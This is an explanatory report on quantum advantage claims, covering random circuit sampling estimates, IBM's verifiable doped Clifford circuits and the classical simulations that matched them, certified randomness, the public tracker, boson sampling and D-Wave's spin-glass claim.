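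In the newest run, from late 2026, researchers at the company BlueQubit sampled a 78-qubit, 40-cycle circuit on IBM's Nighthawk r2 chip with no special calibration.

| Machine | Qubits, cycles | Fidelity | Quantum time | Classical estimate | Matched by a classical run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuchongzhi 2.0 (2021) | 56, 20 | 0.0007 | 1.2 hours | 8 years, now seconds | On paper only |
| Zuchongzhi 2.1 (2021) | 60, 24 | 0.0004 | 4.2 hours | 48,000 years, now minutes | Near tie on paper |
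| Sycamore (2023) | 70, 24 | 0.002 | Minutes per million strings, at the 2019 rate | 50 years | No |
| Sycamore (2023) | 67, 32 | 0.001 | Minutes per million strings, at the 2019 rate | 12 to 10^13 years | No |
| Quantinuum H2 (2024) | 56, 20 | 0.17 | 1.6 seconds per string | 57 years | No |
| Willow (2024) | Up to 105, depth not in the headline | Not in the headline | Under 5 minutes | 10^25 years | No |
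| Zuchongzhi 3.0 (2024) | 83, 32 | 0.00025 | A few hundred seconds per million strings | 6.4 billion years | No |
| Quantinuum Helios (2025) | 98, 26 | 0.045 | 1.4 seconds per string | 2 × 10^14 years | No |
| IBM Nighthawk r2 (2026) | 78, 40 | 0.00018 | 22 seconds per million strings | 2.7 million years | No |

The classical estimates for H2 and Helios come from BlueQubit and, like most of the others, are for a million strings. The 57 years estimated for H2's task works out to about half an hour per string on Frontier, so H2 is faster by a factor of roughly 1,100.

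Even that lead depends on how many strings are drawn from each circuit. The full state of 56 qubits takes up about 576 petabytes, and Gao, Fan and colleagues put Frontier's combined memory and storage at 762 petabytes. In principle, a program like IBM's disk-based one could therefore store the state and then draw any number of strings from it. At the disk speed IBM assumed for Summit, five transfers of the state would take about 17 days, close to the 18 days H2 would need for a million strings. Circuits in which any two qubits can interact might need more transfers. But Quantinuum took only 20 to 100 strings from each of hundreds of circuits, and a classical simulation would have to start again for each circuit.

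### How the cost grows

*Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* gives a simple formula for the number of operations a tensor network program needs:

operations = 8 × 10 × N × F × C

N is the number of strings, F the fidelity to match and C the number of complex multiplications needed for one exact amplitude. The factor of 10 accounts for the roughly ten candidates the program calculates for each string it accepts, and the 8 converts complex multiplications into machine operations. For the 78-qubit circuit, with a million strings, a fidelity of 0.00018 and C of about 2.5 × 10^27, the formula gives 3.5 × 10^31 operations. Frontier peaks at 2 × 10^18 operations per second. At a fifth of that speed, it would need 2.7 million years.

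Nearly all the growth comes from C, which depends on the size of the largest array during the contraction. In BlueQubit's shallower circuits, each extra cycle adds about three indices to that array. Each index doubles the array's size, so one extra cycle multiplies the work by about eight, and four extra cycles multiply it by several thousand.

| Cycles | Numbers in the largest array | Chip's fidelity | Estimated time on Frontier |
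|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^34 | 0.023 | 22 seconds |
| 20 | 2^48 | 0.010 | 18 hours |
| 24 | 2^57 | 0.0045 | 1.3 years |
| 28 | 2^70 | 0.0020 | 1,700 years |
| 32 | 2^78 | 0.0009 | 280,000 years |
| 36 | 2^82 | 0.0004 | 4.2 million years |
| 40 | 2^82 | 0.00018 | 2.7 million years |

Extra cycles add far less work for the chip than for a classical simulator. Going from 20 cycles to 24 reduces the chip's fidelity by a factor of 2.2, so it needs about five times as many strings to show the same signal, while classical simulation takes more than 600 times as much computation. That increase more than cancels the 220-fold reduction in the GPU-hours needed to simulate Sycamore between 2021 and 2024.

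A chip can run the extra cycles and still produce a detectable signal only if its errors are rare. The 40-cycle circuit has 1,330 two-qubit gates, and Nighthawk's typical error rate for them is 0.15 per cent. With Sycamore's 0.62 per cent, the fidelity would have been about 500 times lower, and detecting the signal would have taken some 270,000 times as many strings. Most of the progress since 2019 that matters for sampling is in these error rates, which appear in announcements less often than qubit counts.

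More qubits don't always make a circuit much harder to simulate. *How to Design a Classically Difficult Random Quantum Circuit* (2025) calculates that Zuchongzhi's 56-qubit circuit would have been barely harder to simulate than Sycamore's 53-qubit one if USTC had copied Google's arrangement of gates. A better arrangement would also have made Google's 70-qubit circuit at least ten times harder to simulate.

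For the 78-qubit circuit, extra depth increases the chip's advantage only up to around 36 cycles, so the 40-cycle task in BlueQubit's headline is slightly easier than the 36-cycle one. Beyond that depth, only adding qubits makes the task much harder.

### What the estimates assume about memory

Because slicing adds work, the estimated running time of a contraction depends heavily on the memory available. *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* gives three estimates for simulating the same 67-qubit task on the Frontier supercomputer. The simulation takes 10^13 years if each processor works within its own memory, about 10,000 years if the program can treat all of Frontier's working memory as one pool, and 12 years if it can also use the disks. The last two figures ignore the time needed to move data, an assumption the Google team calls unrealistic. By the time the paper appeared in a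 journal in October 2024, the figure being quoted was 3,600 years, according to Physics World.

A headline could have used any of these figures. IBM's reply to the 2019 claim also relied on using disks as memory, so a reader who knew that would have picked the 12-year figure.

The other large assumption is how much work the program can reuse between strings. *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025) explains that newer estimates account for both memory limits and this reuse. The next table compares BlueQubit's estimates, which assume unlimited memory and no reuse, with those of Gao, Fan and colleagues, which assume limited memory and allow reuse.

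| Circuit | No reuse, unlimited memory | Reuse, Frontier's memory | Reuse, memory plus all storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore, 53 qubits | 11 days | 1.6 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Zuchongzhi 2.0, 56 qubits | 37 days | 5.3 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Zuchongzhi 2.1, 60 qubits | 1.3 years | About 6 minutes | 55 seconds |
| Sycamore, 70 qubits | 1,200 years | 62 years | 1.1 years |
| Sycamore, 67 qubits | 1,300 years | 3,600 years | 7.2 years |
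| Zuchongzhi 3.0, 83 qubits | 170 million years | 6.4 billion years | 57 million years |

On the 53-qubit circuit, reuse within Frontier's real memory cuts the work by a factor of about 600,000. On the 70-qubit circuit it cuts the work by a factor of 20, and on the two largest circuits the shortage of memory adds more work than reuse saves. This is the best evidence that the newer claims differ in kind from the 2019 one, because the estimates already include the tricks that let classical computers beat Sycamore, and those tricks stop working when the arrays no longer fit in memory.

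Even so, the estimated runtimes vary widely with the simulation method. For the 78-qubit Nighthawk circuit, BlueQubit's researchers found no contraction that would take less than 3 × 10^11 years within Frontier's memory. A hybrid method similar to the one Google used in 2019 would take 290 million years. With unlimited memory, contraction would take 2.7 million years, but storing and updating the full state would take only 1,200 years, because it produces every amplitude at once. Nobody can use this last method, since it would need about 240 million times Frontier's memory, but it shows that most of the 2.7 million years reflects the choice of method.

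Similarly, scaling full-state simulation from 78 qubits to Willow's 105, at 40 cycles, gives about 2 × 10^11 years. That is about 14 orders of magnitude below Google's estimate of 10^25 years but still longer than the age of the universe, so Willow's lead on this task does not depend on Google's estimate being even roughly right.

The estimates also depend on how thoroughly a team searches for a contraction order. BlueQubit found that searches lasting minutes on one processor core overstated the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 100,000, compared with five-hour searches on 128 cores. This bias always favours the quantum machine, so an outsider should ask how long the team searched before believing its figure.

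### Checking the strings

Scoring a chip's output directly is harder than imitating the chip, because the calculation must be exact and the checker can't choose the strings. *Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction* describes how a Chinese team directly scored three million strings from Sycamore's 20-cycle circuits.

Pan and Zhang had reduced the computation in 2021 by choosing strings with many bits in common. A checker can't choose the strings, but even unrelated strings share some bits. Suppose the contraction brings in the output bits one at a time. After the first bit, there are only two versions of the intermediate array, one for strings that begin with 0 and one for those that begin with 1. After ten bits there are at most 1,024, however many strings need checking. The calculation forms a tree, and the program computes each branch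 once for all the strings that share it, so each string needs its own calculation only near the tips.

The team looked for a contraction order that puts the heavy computation near the trunk. Their program also finished each branch before starting the next, so computing three million amplitudes took only about twice as much memory as computing a single one. In theory, this was 1,328 times faster than treating the strings separately. The first version was only 40 times faster because the millions of tiny contractions near the tips kept the processors waiting for data. The team recovered most of the remaining speedup by merging those contractions.

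The job took 8.5 days on nearly 42 million processor cores and cost around 1.5 million yuan. It gave a score of 0.00191 ± 0.00058, consistent with Google's estimate of 0.00224.

The team expected the same method could soon check Zuchongzhi's strings from 2021, but nobody seems to have done so. Those chips had lower scores, so checking their strings with equal confidence takes more of them, about 20 million for the 56-qubit circuit and 67 million for the 60-qubit one. With the tree, the amount of computation grows more slowly than the number of strings. The team thought Google's 70-qubit circuit was probably out of reach.

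The largest circuits can't be checked directly because computing the exact amplitude of even one output string takes too long. For the 78-qubit circuit, it would take the entire Frontier supercomputer about 1,500 years. Experimenters instead divide the chip into separate patches, score each patch and multiply the results. For Zuchongzhi 3.0, four patches gave a fidelity of 0.00030, compared with the 0.00033 predicted from the error rates of the chip's components. The theorist Bill Fefferman told Physics World that he doesn't think checks on smaller problems are enough. His objection is reasonable, but this kind of extrapolation did predict Sycamore's scores correctly.

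### Certified random numbers

Google's 2023 paper names one promising use for random circuit sampling, generating random numbers that a customer can trust without trusting the supplier. Aaronson proposed the idea in 2018. The customer uses a short random seed to choose circuits and sends them to a remote quantum computer, whose operator must quickly return the measured strings. The customer later calculates the ideal probabilities of some of the strings to compute the score. A high score and a fast reply imply that a quantum device made the strings, since a classical program would have taken too long, and the outcomes of quantum measurements are unpredictable even to the operator.

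*Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025) reports the first demonstration, in which a client used Quantinuum's 56-qubit H2-1 machine over the internet. Several supercomputers, with a combined speed of 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, checked the output. The experiment produced 71,313 certified bits, or about nine kilobytes.

The certificate holds only under certain assumptions, including limits on how the operator might cheat. The circuits must also be too hard to simulate before the deadline but easy enough for the client to check afterwards, which rules out the very hard circuits that attract the most attention. Better classical algorithms make checking faster, but they also help an operator who wants to cheat. The client can't know whether the operator has a faster, unpublished program.

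Critics also object on statistical grounds. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* argues that 20 to 100 strings per circuit are too few to examine how closely the machine's output follows any one distribution, and considers this especially relevant to certified randomness. When the critics asked for larger samples in 2024, Quantinuum replied that the sample size was optimal for its purposes. Small samples do help in this application, because a cheat who has to simulate a new circuit every time can't spread the computation over many strings.

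So a use exists, but customers would have to distrust their supplier, own or rent a supercomputer and need very few random bits.

### What nobody has matched

As of early December 2026, no published classical run seems to match Google's 67- and 70-qubit circuits, H2, Willow, Zuchongzhi 3.0, Helios or Nighthawk r2. The nearest attempt on a chip of Willow's size is *Simulating and Sampling from Quantum Circuits with 2D Tensor Networks* (2025), which simulates all 105 qubits in Willow's layout. But its circuits imitate the gradual evolution of a physical system, which makes them much easier to compress than random ones. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) matched IBM's structured 2026 circuits with only eight GPUs, but their method relies on structure that random circuits lack.

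Some of the seven claims are safer than others. H2's claim is vulnerable to any method that can reuse work across many strings from one circuit. Among the superconducting chips, Google's 70-qubit run is the most vulnerable. The estimate of 62 years on Frontier would have to fall by a factor of about ten million to match a chip working at Sycamore's rate. IBM's disk method cut the 2019 estimate by a factor of 1.4 million, so a drop of that size would be unusual but not unheard of. The estimate for Zuchongzhi 2.1 fell from Google's 40 days in April 2023 to USTC's six minutes in December 2024, a factor of about 9,000, partly because USTC allowed the program to pool Frontier's memory.

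Nighthawk's claim has had only days of outside scrutiny, and its margin over one spoofing method is small. BlueQubit's researchers tested a method that cuts off one weakly connected corner qubit and samples the rest exactly. On their simulated circuits, it scores about 0.00011, against 0.00018 for the chip, and at 36 cycles it scores slightly more than the chip. The attack is useless at present because it takes about 3,000 times as much computation as imitating the chip honestly. But it means a high score alone would not prove that all 78 qubits took part.

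Using BlueQubit's formula for every circuit removes the differences between the teams' assumptions. The hardest circuit anyone had run by 2019 would take Frontier 11 days to simulate. That time rises to 1.3 years for 2021, about 1,300 years for 2023, 170 million years for 2024 (leaving out Willow) and 2 × 10^14 years for 2025. Over the same period, the best estimate for the 2019 task fell from 10,000 years to under two seconds. Google's 2019 prediction that hardware would outpace simulation has held up far better over seven years than its 10,000-year estimate.

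## IBM's verifiable sampling claims of 2026 and their classical simulation

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced that an IBM chip had taken about 15 minutes to finish a sampling task that leading classical methods could not finish in a feasible amount of time. They also gave a guaranteed minimum for the chip's fidelity on the hard circuit itself, which Google could not do in 2019. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era." Before the end of August, three researchers in Singapore and at Nvidia had calculated the probability of every string in the chip's output.

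IBM's task, doped Clifford sampling, is similar to random circuit sampling but more structured. The structure lets the experimenters catch errors, but rivals also used it to simulate the task on classical computers.

### Clifford gates, T gates and check qubits

Both kinds of gate are easiest to understand by how they change strings of the letters I, X, Y and Z, which the Pauli-path algorithm also uses to describe the chip's state. A Clifford gate turns each string into exactly one string. If a circuit has only Clifford gates, 70 strings are enough to define the state of 70 qubits, so a laptop can track them through each layer instead of storing 2^70 amplitudes.

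A T gate is a small rotation about a qubit's Z axis. It leaves I and Z unchanged but turns X into an equal blend of X and Y, so each T gate can double the number of strings to follow. "Doping" a Clifford circuit means adding T gates to it. Better methods avoid a full doubling, but theorists conjecture that methods of this family still need about 2^(0.228t) terms for t T gates. IBM's circuit had 468 T gates, which would require about 10^32 terms.

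The Clifford structure also makes errors detectable. In a Clifford circuit, engineers know in advance what certain combined measurements should give. They connect an extra check qubit to the relevant data qubits and discard the run if it gives the wrong reading. A check can combine different moments in the circuit as well as different qubits, so physicists call a set of these checks a spacetime code. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari (2025) had used checks like these to raise the fidelity of Clifford circuits by a factor of up to 236 in *Low-overhead error detection with spacetime codes*.

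The July experiment had 70 data qubits in a line, 27 check qubits and 70 layers of two-qubit gates. Marin Ivezic's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) reports that the chip ran the circuit about 3.5 million times in 16.1 minutes. Only 2,051 runs passed every check, about one in 1,700. The strings from those runs had a fidelity of at least 0.284, about 140 times Sycamore's, so a classical simulation matching that fidelity could skip much less of the work.

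IBM called the data qubits "logical qubits", a term that usually implies error correction. Ivezic points out that these checks only detect errors. This matters on larger machines because the share of runs that survive the checks becomes too small to be practical.

### Certifying a circuit that nobody can simulate

In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) begin by running the circuit without its T gates. The fidelity of this simplified circuit is the average result of all the combined measurements whose outcomes would be predictable in a perfect run. A random selection of these measurements gives a good estimate without any assumptions about the noise. For a 64-qubit circuit that replaced the July one, the team picked 80 measurements, ran the circuit 250,000 times for each and found a fidelity of 0.38.

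The team then adds T gates only where they leave every check unchanged. When a check is traced back through the circuit, it acts on each qubit at each moment as I, X, Y or Z. A T gate is allowed wherever all the checks act as I or Z. T gates add no noise of their own on IBM's chips, because the control software implements them by adjusting the phase of later pulses. The circuit should therefore have the same errors with T gates as without them, and the checks should detect the same ones. The measured pattern of failed checks was nearly identical in the two cases.

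The one remaining difference is that some errors with no effect on the Clifford circuit's output can become harmful when T gates are added. From simulated errors, the team estimated that this could lower the fidelity by at most about 0.01. Subtracting the upper limit of that loss from the lower limit of the measured fidelity gave a minimum fidelity of 0.349, with 95 per cent confidence.

The guarantee needs weaker assumptions than Google's extrapolated XEB scores did, but it still requires trust in the device. The team assumes that the T gates are noiseless and that the noise amounts to random X, Y and Z errors, and it randomises the gates to bring the noise closer to that form. A more important limit for the headline claim is that the guarantee covers only the quality of the chip's output. For the classical baseline, IBM's team estimated how long the known methods would take, much as Google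 had done.

### The August reply

Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, exploited the arrangement of the qubits in a line. A program that simulates the circuit layer by layer has to hold up to 2^70 amplitudes. Their program instead works along the line. It starts with everything that happens to the qubit at one end, from the first layer to the last, then adds the next qubit, and continues to the other end.

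At each point, the program only has to store the links between the qubits it has already processed and the next one. Neighbouring qubits share a gate in every other layer, so 70 layers give 35 links. IBM's two-qubit gate splits into two terms, so each link is an index with two values. The largest array therefore has 2^35 entries, which take up about 275 gigabytes and fit in the memory of eight GPUs.

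A T gate acts on a single qubit and adds no links, so the program merges it into a neighbouring array. The work is therefore the same with 468 T gates as with none. It depends instead on the circuit's depth, because every two extra layers double the size of the array.

A two-qubit gate that splits into four terms, as Google's does, would have raised the largest array to 2^69 entries. IBM could not simply switch to such a gate, because the checks work only with Clifford gates, and a four-term Clifford gate might take several of the chip's native gates to build.

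The best contraction order that IBM's team found with general-purpose search software needed an array of 2^43 entries, 256 times as many as the simple sweep. Manabe and colleagues tried the same software on circuits of this type and found that it failed to find the simple sweep once the circuits were deep. They also confirmed with a separate algorithm that no order could need fewer than 2^35 entries. The software treated the circuit as an arbitrary network, while people could use its regular layout to find a better order.

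Each contraction took about 32 seconds on eight GPUs and gave the amplitudes of 256 strings, including one that the chip had produced. With 256 GPUs, the team calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published strings in 37.3 minutes. These probabilities imply a fidelity of about 0.35 (95 per cent range 0.30 to 0.40). That is consistent with IBM's guaranteed minimum of 0.284, so the classical calculation supported the claim about the chip's quality, as happened with Sycamore.

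Producing new strings is a separate task from calculating the probabilities of existing ones. To match a fidelity of 0.284, a classical program could mix 583 nearly perfect samples with 1,468 random strings. Manabe and colleagues estimated that this would take 10.6 minutes on the same GPUs, compared with 16.1 minutes on the chip, but they did not run the program.

IBM's team responded by joining the ends of the line to make a ring. A sweep around a ring has two open edges instead of one, and by Manabe and colleagues' formula the largest array grows to 2^64 entries, about half a billion times as many as before. Manabe and colleagues judged the new circuit beyond their methods, and all three joined IBM's revised paper as co-authors.

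The ring has 64 data qubits, 12 check qubits, 73 layers and 314 T gates. The chip took 14.5 minutes to produce 1,389 strings that passed the checks, with a guaranteed fidelity of 0.349. Martiel and colleagues wrote that they expected the simulation time for this particular circuit to change as classical methods improved.

### Two more circuits on eight GPUs

In November, Qiu and colleagues simulated the ring and an older 70-qubit circuit that IBM had posted in April. The April circuit has no T gates. It was supposed to be hard to simulate because its qubits are measured along unusual axes after a Clifford circuit entangles them. IBM's team had estimated that a classical simulation would take up to 10^25 seconds, or about 3 × 10^17 years.

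That estimate was so high because the two halves of the chip are maximally entangled, which makes programs that compress the state ineffective. But maximal entanglement also makes each half's output, taken alone, completely random. Qiu and colleagues could therefore choose 35 of the output bits at random, without simulating anything. Once those bits are fixed, the state of the other 35 qubits has only 2^35 amplitudes, which fit on two GPUs, and the program samples the remaining bits from that state.

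Eight GPUs produced 1,726 samples in 21 minutes, compared with 32.5 minutes for the chip. Apart from rounding errors, the samples came from the ideal distribution. The method needs about 32 times as much memory for every ten extra qubits, so it would become impractical for GPU clusters somewhere between 80 and 90 qubits.

The T gates inside the ring rule out this shortcut. Instead, the program replaces each T gate with an extra qubit, which turns the circuit into a Clifford circuit on 378 qubits, and then removes the extra qubits one at a time while keeping a running table. The table's size depends on the order of removal. K. Renaud had already found an order that kept the table to at most 2^36 entries and used it to calculate the probabilities of the chip's strings. Qiu and colleagues halved the memory required and split the table into slices that each fit on one GPU.

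To draw a sample, the program picks the first 44 bits at random, calculates the amplitudes of all 2^20 possible endings and draws one of them with the right probability. This is exact only if all the 44-bit beginnings are equally likely. To measure the error, the team chose 64 samples before the run and recomputed their amplitudes at higher precision. These checks guaranteed a fidelity of at least 0.908. Even for a perfect sampler, 64 checks could not have guaranteed more than 0.911.

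| Circuit | Posted in 2026 | Chip's samples and time | Chip's fidelity | Classical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits in a line, no T gates | 29 April | 1,726 in 32.5 minutes | 0.37 | Sampled in 21 minutes on 8 GPUs |
| 70 qubits in a line, 468 T gates | 9 July | 2,051 in 16.1 minutes | At least 0.284 | Probabilities of all strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs |
| 64 qubits in a ring, 314 T gates | 11 September | 1,389 in 14.5 minutes | At least 0.349 | Sampled in 14.4 minutes on 8 GPUs |
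| Revised 64-qubit circuit | 10 November | Not given | At least 0.162 | None by late November |

For the ring, the GPUs took 864 seconds and the chip took 870. Qiu and colleagues call this a tie, because their figure leaves out queueing and some of the start-up time. Calling this a tie understates the classical result, because the GPUs produced much better samples than the chip. They could have matched the chip's fidelity of 0.349 in about five minutes by mixing about 485 good samples with random strings. Using more GPUs would also shorten the run.

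### How the checks made the circuit easier

Qiu and colleagues attribute the ring's weakness to the checks that made its fidelity measurable. A check spreads across the chip when traced back from the end of the circuit, and after a few layers it acts on any given qubit as X, Y or Z almost at random. With several checks, at least one nearly always acts as X or Y at a given position, which rules out a T gate there. Most of the allowed positions are therefore near the end. On the July circuit, 3 to 7 per cent of positions in each of the first 59 layers are allowed, compared with 89 per cent in the last layer. On the ring, 278 of the 314 T gates are in the last ten layers, and only one is in the first 50.

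Late T gates add little work because there are few layers left for their effects to spread. Suppose one divides the circuit at some layer. Qiu and colleagues proved that there is an order whose largest table has at most 2^w entries, where

w = k + e + 1 + g

Here k is the number of independent T gates before the dividing layer, e is the entanglement, in bits, that the Clifford gates have created by then, and g is the number of later two-qubit gates that cross the moving edge of the sweep. T gates after the dividing layer don't appear in the formula, and they increase the running time only in proportion to their number. With the division after layer 52 of the ring, the formula gives 2 + 31 + 1 + 22 = 56, of which the T gates contribute only 2. The best known order is much better, with w = 36.

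The team then moved some of the ring's T gates to random positions in the first half, ignoring the checks. With 36 gates moved, w rose from 39 to 54 in a short search, making the table about 30,000 times larger. Moving just six gates made the circuit too hard for the team's program to simulate. The total number of T gates, which IBM's press release had given as a measure of the circuit's complexity, was therefore a poor guide to how hard the circuit was to simulate.

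Qiu and colleagues argue that verifiable circuits are not always easy to simulate. They constructed circuits with many allowed positions for T gates and no loss of guaranteed fidelity. They also generated random circuits with IBM's public software for finding checks. When there were half as many layers as qubits, the checks allowed T gates at every position in the first half of the circuit. With equal numbers of layers and qubits, few positions remained, but enough to make simulation hard. It took one and a half times as many layers as qubits to close every position in the first half, which happened in 59 of 60 circuits. The team could not work out the allowed positions for the ring itself because IBM had not published the layout of its checks.

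IBM's next circuit fits the explanation. Within a week of Qiu and colleagues' submission, IBM researchers posted a 64-qubit circuit with 35 T gates in the first 35 layers. The best order Qiu and colleagues could find for it has w = 61, far more than their program can handle. The new circuit has seven checks instead of 12, and its guaranteed fidelity is 0.162, less than half the ring's. Two circuits aren't enough to establish a trade-off, and a large w doesn't rule out other classical methods, but the newest claim had not been refuted as of late November.

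### Whether AI took part

No primary source confirms that AI took part in any of these simulations. The suggestion that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped break one of IBM's claims seems to come from a Quantum Pirates newsletter of 2 August, whose headline begins *IBM Quantum advantage, Claude cracks HAWK PQC*. The two stories are unrelated, and the newsletter does not connect Claude with any challenge to IBM's circuits. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's researchers used a Claude model to find an attack that halved the scheme's effective key strength, which took about 60 hours of mostly autonomous work.

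In their acknowledgments, Qiu and colleagues thank Renaud and the people who reviewed and contributed to the public tracker, but credit no AI system. Someone may still have used AI to write code, since researchers don't always mention such help.

### The public tracker

IBM and the Chicago researchers posted their circuits and results on a public website, the Quantum Advantage Tracker. IBM, the Flatiron Institute, and the quantum software companies Algorithmiq and BlueQubit helped launch the site in November 2025. The tracker's *Benchmarking quantum advantage* describes quantum advantage as a falsifiable hypothesis that needs repeated testing.

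Anyone can submit a circuit, or a better result for an existing one, by following the tracker's *Submit your quantum advantage candidate* and providing the problem files, method, hardware and running time. Independent reviewers then discuss the entry publicly on GitHub. They can list it as an active candidate if it appears to challenge the best classical methods, and reclassify it as superseded if a classical program later matches it.

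BlueQubit's "peaked" circuits show how quickly an advantage claim can erode. A peaked circuit makes one output string far more likely than any other. Its designer knows that string, so anyone who has it can check a result immediately. According to IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, a Quantinuum machine found the string in about two hours in October 2025, while BlueQubit extrapolated that a classical computer would need 3.2 million years. By February, new classical programs were solving BlueQubit's circuits in anywhere from seconds to an hour. For a related circuit with about 4,000 two-qubit gates, the tracker's *Advantage trackers* page lists 633 seconds on IBM's chip plus 197 seconds of classical processing. BlueQubit's classical program took 2,400 seconds on one GPU, and a program from IBM's own researchers took 38 seconds.

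The doped circuits followed a similar course. IBM posted the ring on 11 September, Renaud opened a tracker entry on its probabilities 11 days later, and Qiu and colleagues had sampled it by early November. Sycamore's 20-cycle task went 25 months without a full classical run that produced independent strings. Open code explains part of the difference, since Qiu and colleagues built on Renaud's program and on a sampling method that Manabe and colleagues had described. But IBM's circuits were also easier to simulate, because they had structure to exploit and fewer than 2,100 strings to match instead of a million. It is therefore impossible to tell from the record how much of the speed came from the tracker.

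Ivezic noted that while IBM was declaring a quantum advantage era in its press release, the tracker still listed the July circuit as an active candidate in need of further benchmarking.

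## How often quantum advantage claims have been overturned

By LaRose's count, experimenters had claimed quantum advantage eleven times by December 2024. Two of the claims had been refuted because classical computers had done the same task faster. LaRose lists four more as weakly refuted, because someone had published a classical method that would probably beat the quantum computer if run on a larger but realistic machine. He calls two others challenged, and the remaining three had no effective reply.

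If both kinds of refutation count, six of the eleven claims, or 55 per cent, had been overturned. But several of the claims were still recent in 2024, and one paper accounts for four of the six failures. The rate also differed by task, with rivals overturning one of the five random-circuit claims and five of the six others.

### Boson sampling and lost photons

Boson sampling uses light instead of qubits. In the Gaussian version, lasers feed squeezed light, whose photons come in pairs, into a network of beam splitters and mirrors. Detectors at the exits, called modes, record where photons come out, and each pattern of detections is one sample. The probability of a pattern depends on the hafnian of a matrix, a sum with one term for every way of pairing the photons. The time needed for exact simulation therefore grows exponentially with the number of photons.

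| Machine | Announced | Modes | Most photons or clicks | Claimed classical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiuzhang (USTC) | December 2020 | 100 | 76 | 2.5 billion years for a 200-second run |
| Jiuzhang 2.0 (USTC) | June 2021 | 144 | 113 | 10^24 times the machine's time |
| Borealis (Xanadu) | June 2022 | 216 | 219 | 9,000 years per sample |
| Jiuzhang 3.0 (USTC) | April 2023 | 144 | 255 | At least 600 years per sample |
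| Jiuzhang 4.0 (USTC) | August 2025 | 8,176 | 3,050 | Over 10^42 years to set up the simulation |

Researchers began challenging Jiuzhang's claim within months. In August 2021, one group used the fact that photons often left by the same exit to group them in a simulation, which cut the estimated time by a factor of a billion. A month later, Google researchers generated fake samples that matched the statistics of single exits and pairs of exits, at a rate of millions per minute on one workstation. This method fails on random circuits, where any small group of output bits looks uniformly random. It did not settle the question for boson sampling either, because the Borealis team found that its machine's samples fitted the ideal distribution better than the fakes did.

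Photon loss did more to undermine the claims. The earlier machines delivered only about a third to a half of their photons to the detectors. In June 2023, Changhun Oh and colleagues split the light that arrives into a small quantum part and a remainder that is easy to sample because it behaves like ordinary light with random noise. The more photons a machine loses, the smaller the quantum part becomes. Their program stored that part as a matrix product state, the compressed chain of tensors that other researchers had tried on Sycamore. Using one GPU per mode, it needed at most 9.5 minutes of preparation and about an hour to draw ten million samples. The quantum machines had taken a few hundred seconds, so LaRose counts this as a weak refutation of all four claims made by then, including one made six weeks earlier.

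USTC designed its next machine with this attack in mind. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Robust quantum computational advantage with programmable 3050-photon Gaussian boson sampling*, report that Jiuzhang 4.0 produces a sample in 25.6 microseconds. They tested the 2023 method on experiments of three sizes. On the smallest, with 64 inputs of squeezed light, the method's error in pairwise correlations was 0.34, compared with 0.02 for the machine. On the largest, with 1,024 inputs, the compressed state lost practically all the information, and simulating the hardest sample even at that accuracy would take 100,000 GPUs more than two million years.

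The new machine still loses about half its photons. Its overall efficiency is 51 per cent, no better than the 54 per cent of an earlier machine, so its size is mainly what makes it hard to simulate classically. The tests are strong evidence against the 2023 simulation method but little evidence against any later one. Boson sampling also has no single agreed score like XEB, which is one reason *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* bases its argument on random circuits.

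### IBM's 127-qubit magnet

IBM's claim of June 2023 lasted twelve days. Its chip simulated the Ising model, in which each qubit acts as a tiny magnet that responds to its neighbours and to a sideways field. The circuit had 60 layers and 2,880 two-qubit gates. The result was an average, such as the average product of 17 qubits' readings, rather than a list of samples. To remove the effect of noise, the team ran the circuit at deliberately raised noise levels and extrapolated to zero noise. The tensor network methods the team tried for comparison could not handle the full problem.

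The first reply used belief propagation on a tensor network with the same layout as the chip. Updating one tensor accurately requires a summary of everything around it, which usually takes a lot of computation. In belief propagation, as Kshetrimayum and colleagues explain, neighbouring tensors pass each other small summaries, called messages, until the messages stop changing. The result is exact on a network without loops. IBM's chip has few connections per qubit and only long loops, so the approximation worked well, and the whole simulation ran on a laptop in a few minutes.

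Two days later, another group showed that the 17-qubit average depended effectively on only about 100 of the 2,880 gates. Simulating 30 qubits was enough to reproduce IBM's data to within one standard deviation, in less than a second per circuit. By August, there was a program that took three seconds on a single processor. IBM had compared its chip with methods poorly suited to the problem, and the size of the circuit had made it hard to see that most of the gates had little effect on the average.

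### D-Wave's spin glasses

D-Wave builds annealers, which don't run circuits of gates. The machine starts with a strong field that puts every qubit in an equal blend of 0 and 1. Then, over billionths of a second, it weakens the field and strengthens a set of programmed couplings, each of which pushes two qubits to agree or disagree. If the couplings are random, the qubits can't satisfy them all and settle into a disordered state called a spin glass.

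D-Wave used up to 567 qubits for the claim it posted in March 2024, which *Science* published a year later. According to The Quantum Insider's *D-Wave Stakes Claim on Quantum Supremacy For Real-World Problem*, the company said its machine did in minutes what would take Frontier nearly a million years.

That same month, Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, applied belief propagation to the problem. They used this approximation, which takes little compute, while simulating the qubits' evolution, then corrected for loops when measuring the result. For systems small enough to check, their simulations were more accurate than the annealer on cylindrical and diamond lattices and about as accurate on a cubic lattice. For a given annealing time, the computation required grew only in proportion to the number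 of qubits.

D-Wave's researchers and their partners answered in April. King, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in their *Comment on* that paper, called the simulations impressive but listed what they left out:

- the biclique problems, in which the qubits form two groups and each one is coupled to every qubit in the other group;
- the largest three-dimensional lattices, since the simulations had stopped at 54 qubits;
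- annealing times above 20 nanoseconds, when D-Wave had gone up to 40;
- correlations among four qubits, and samples of the full state.

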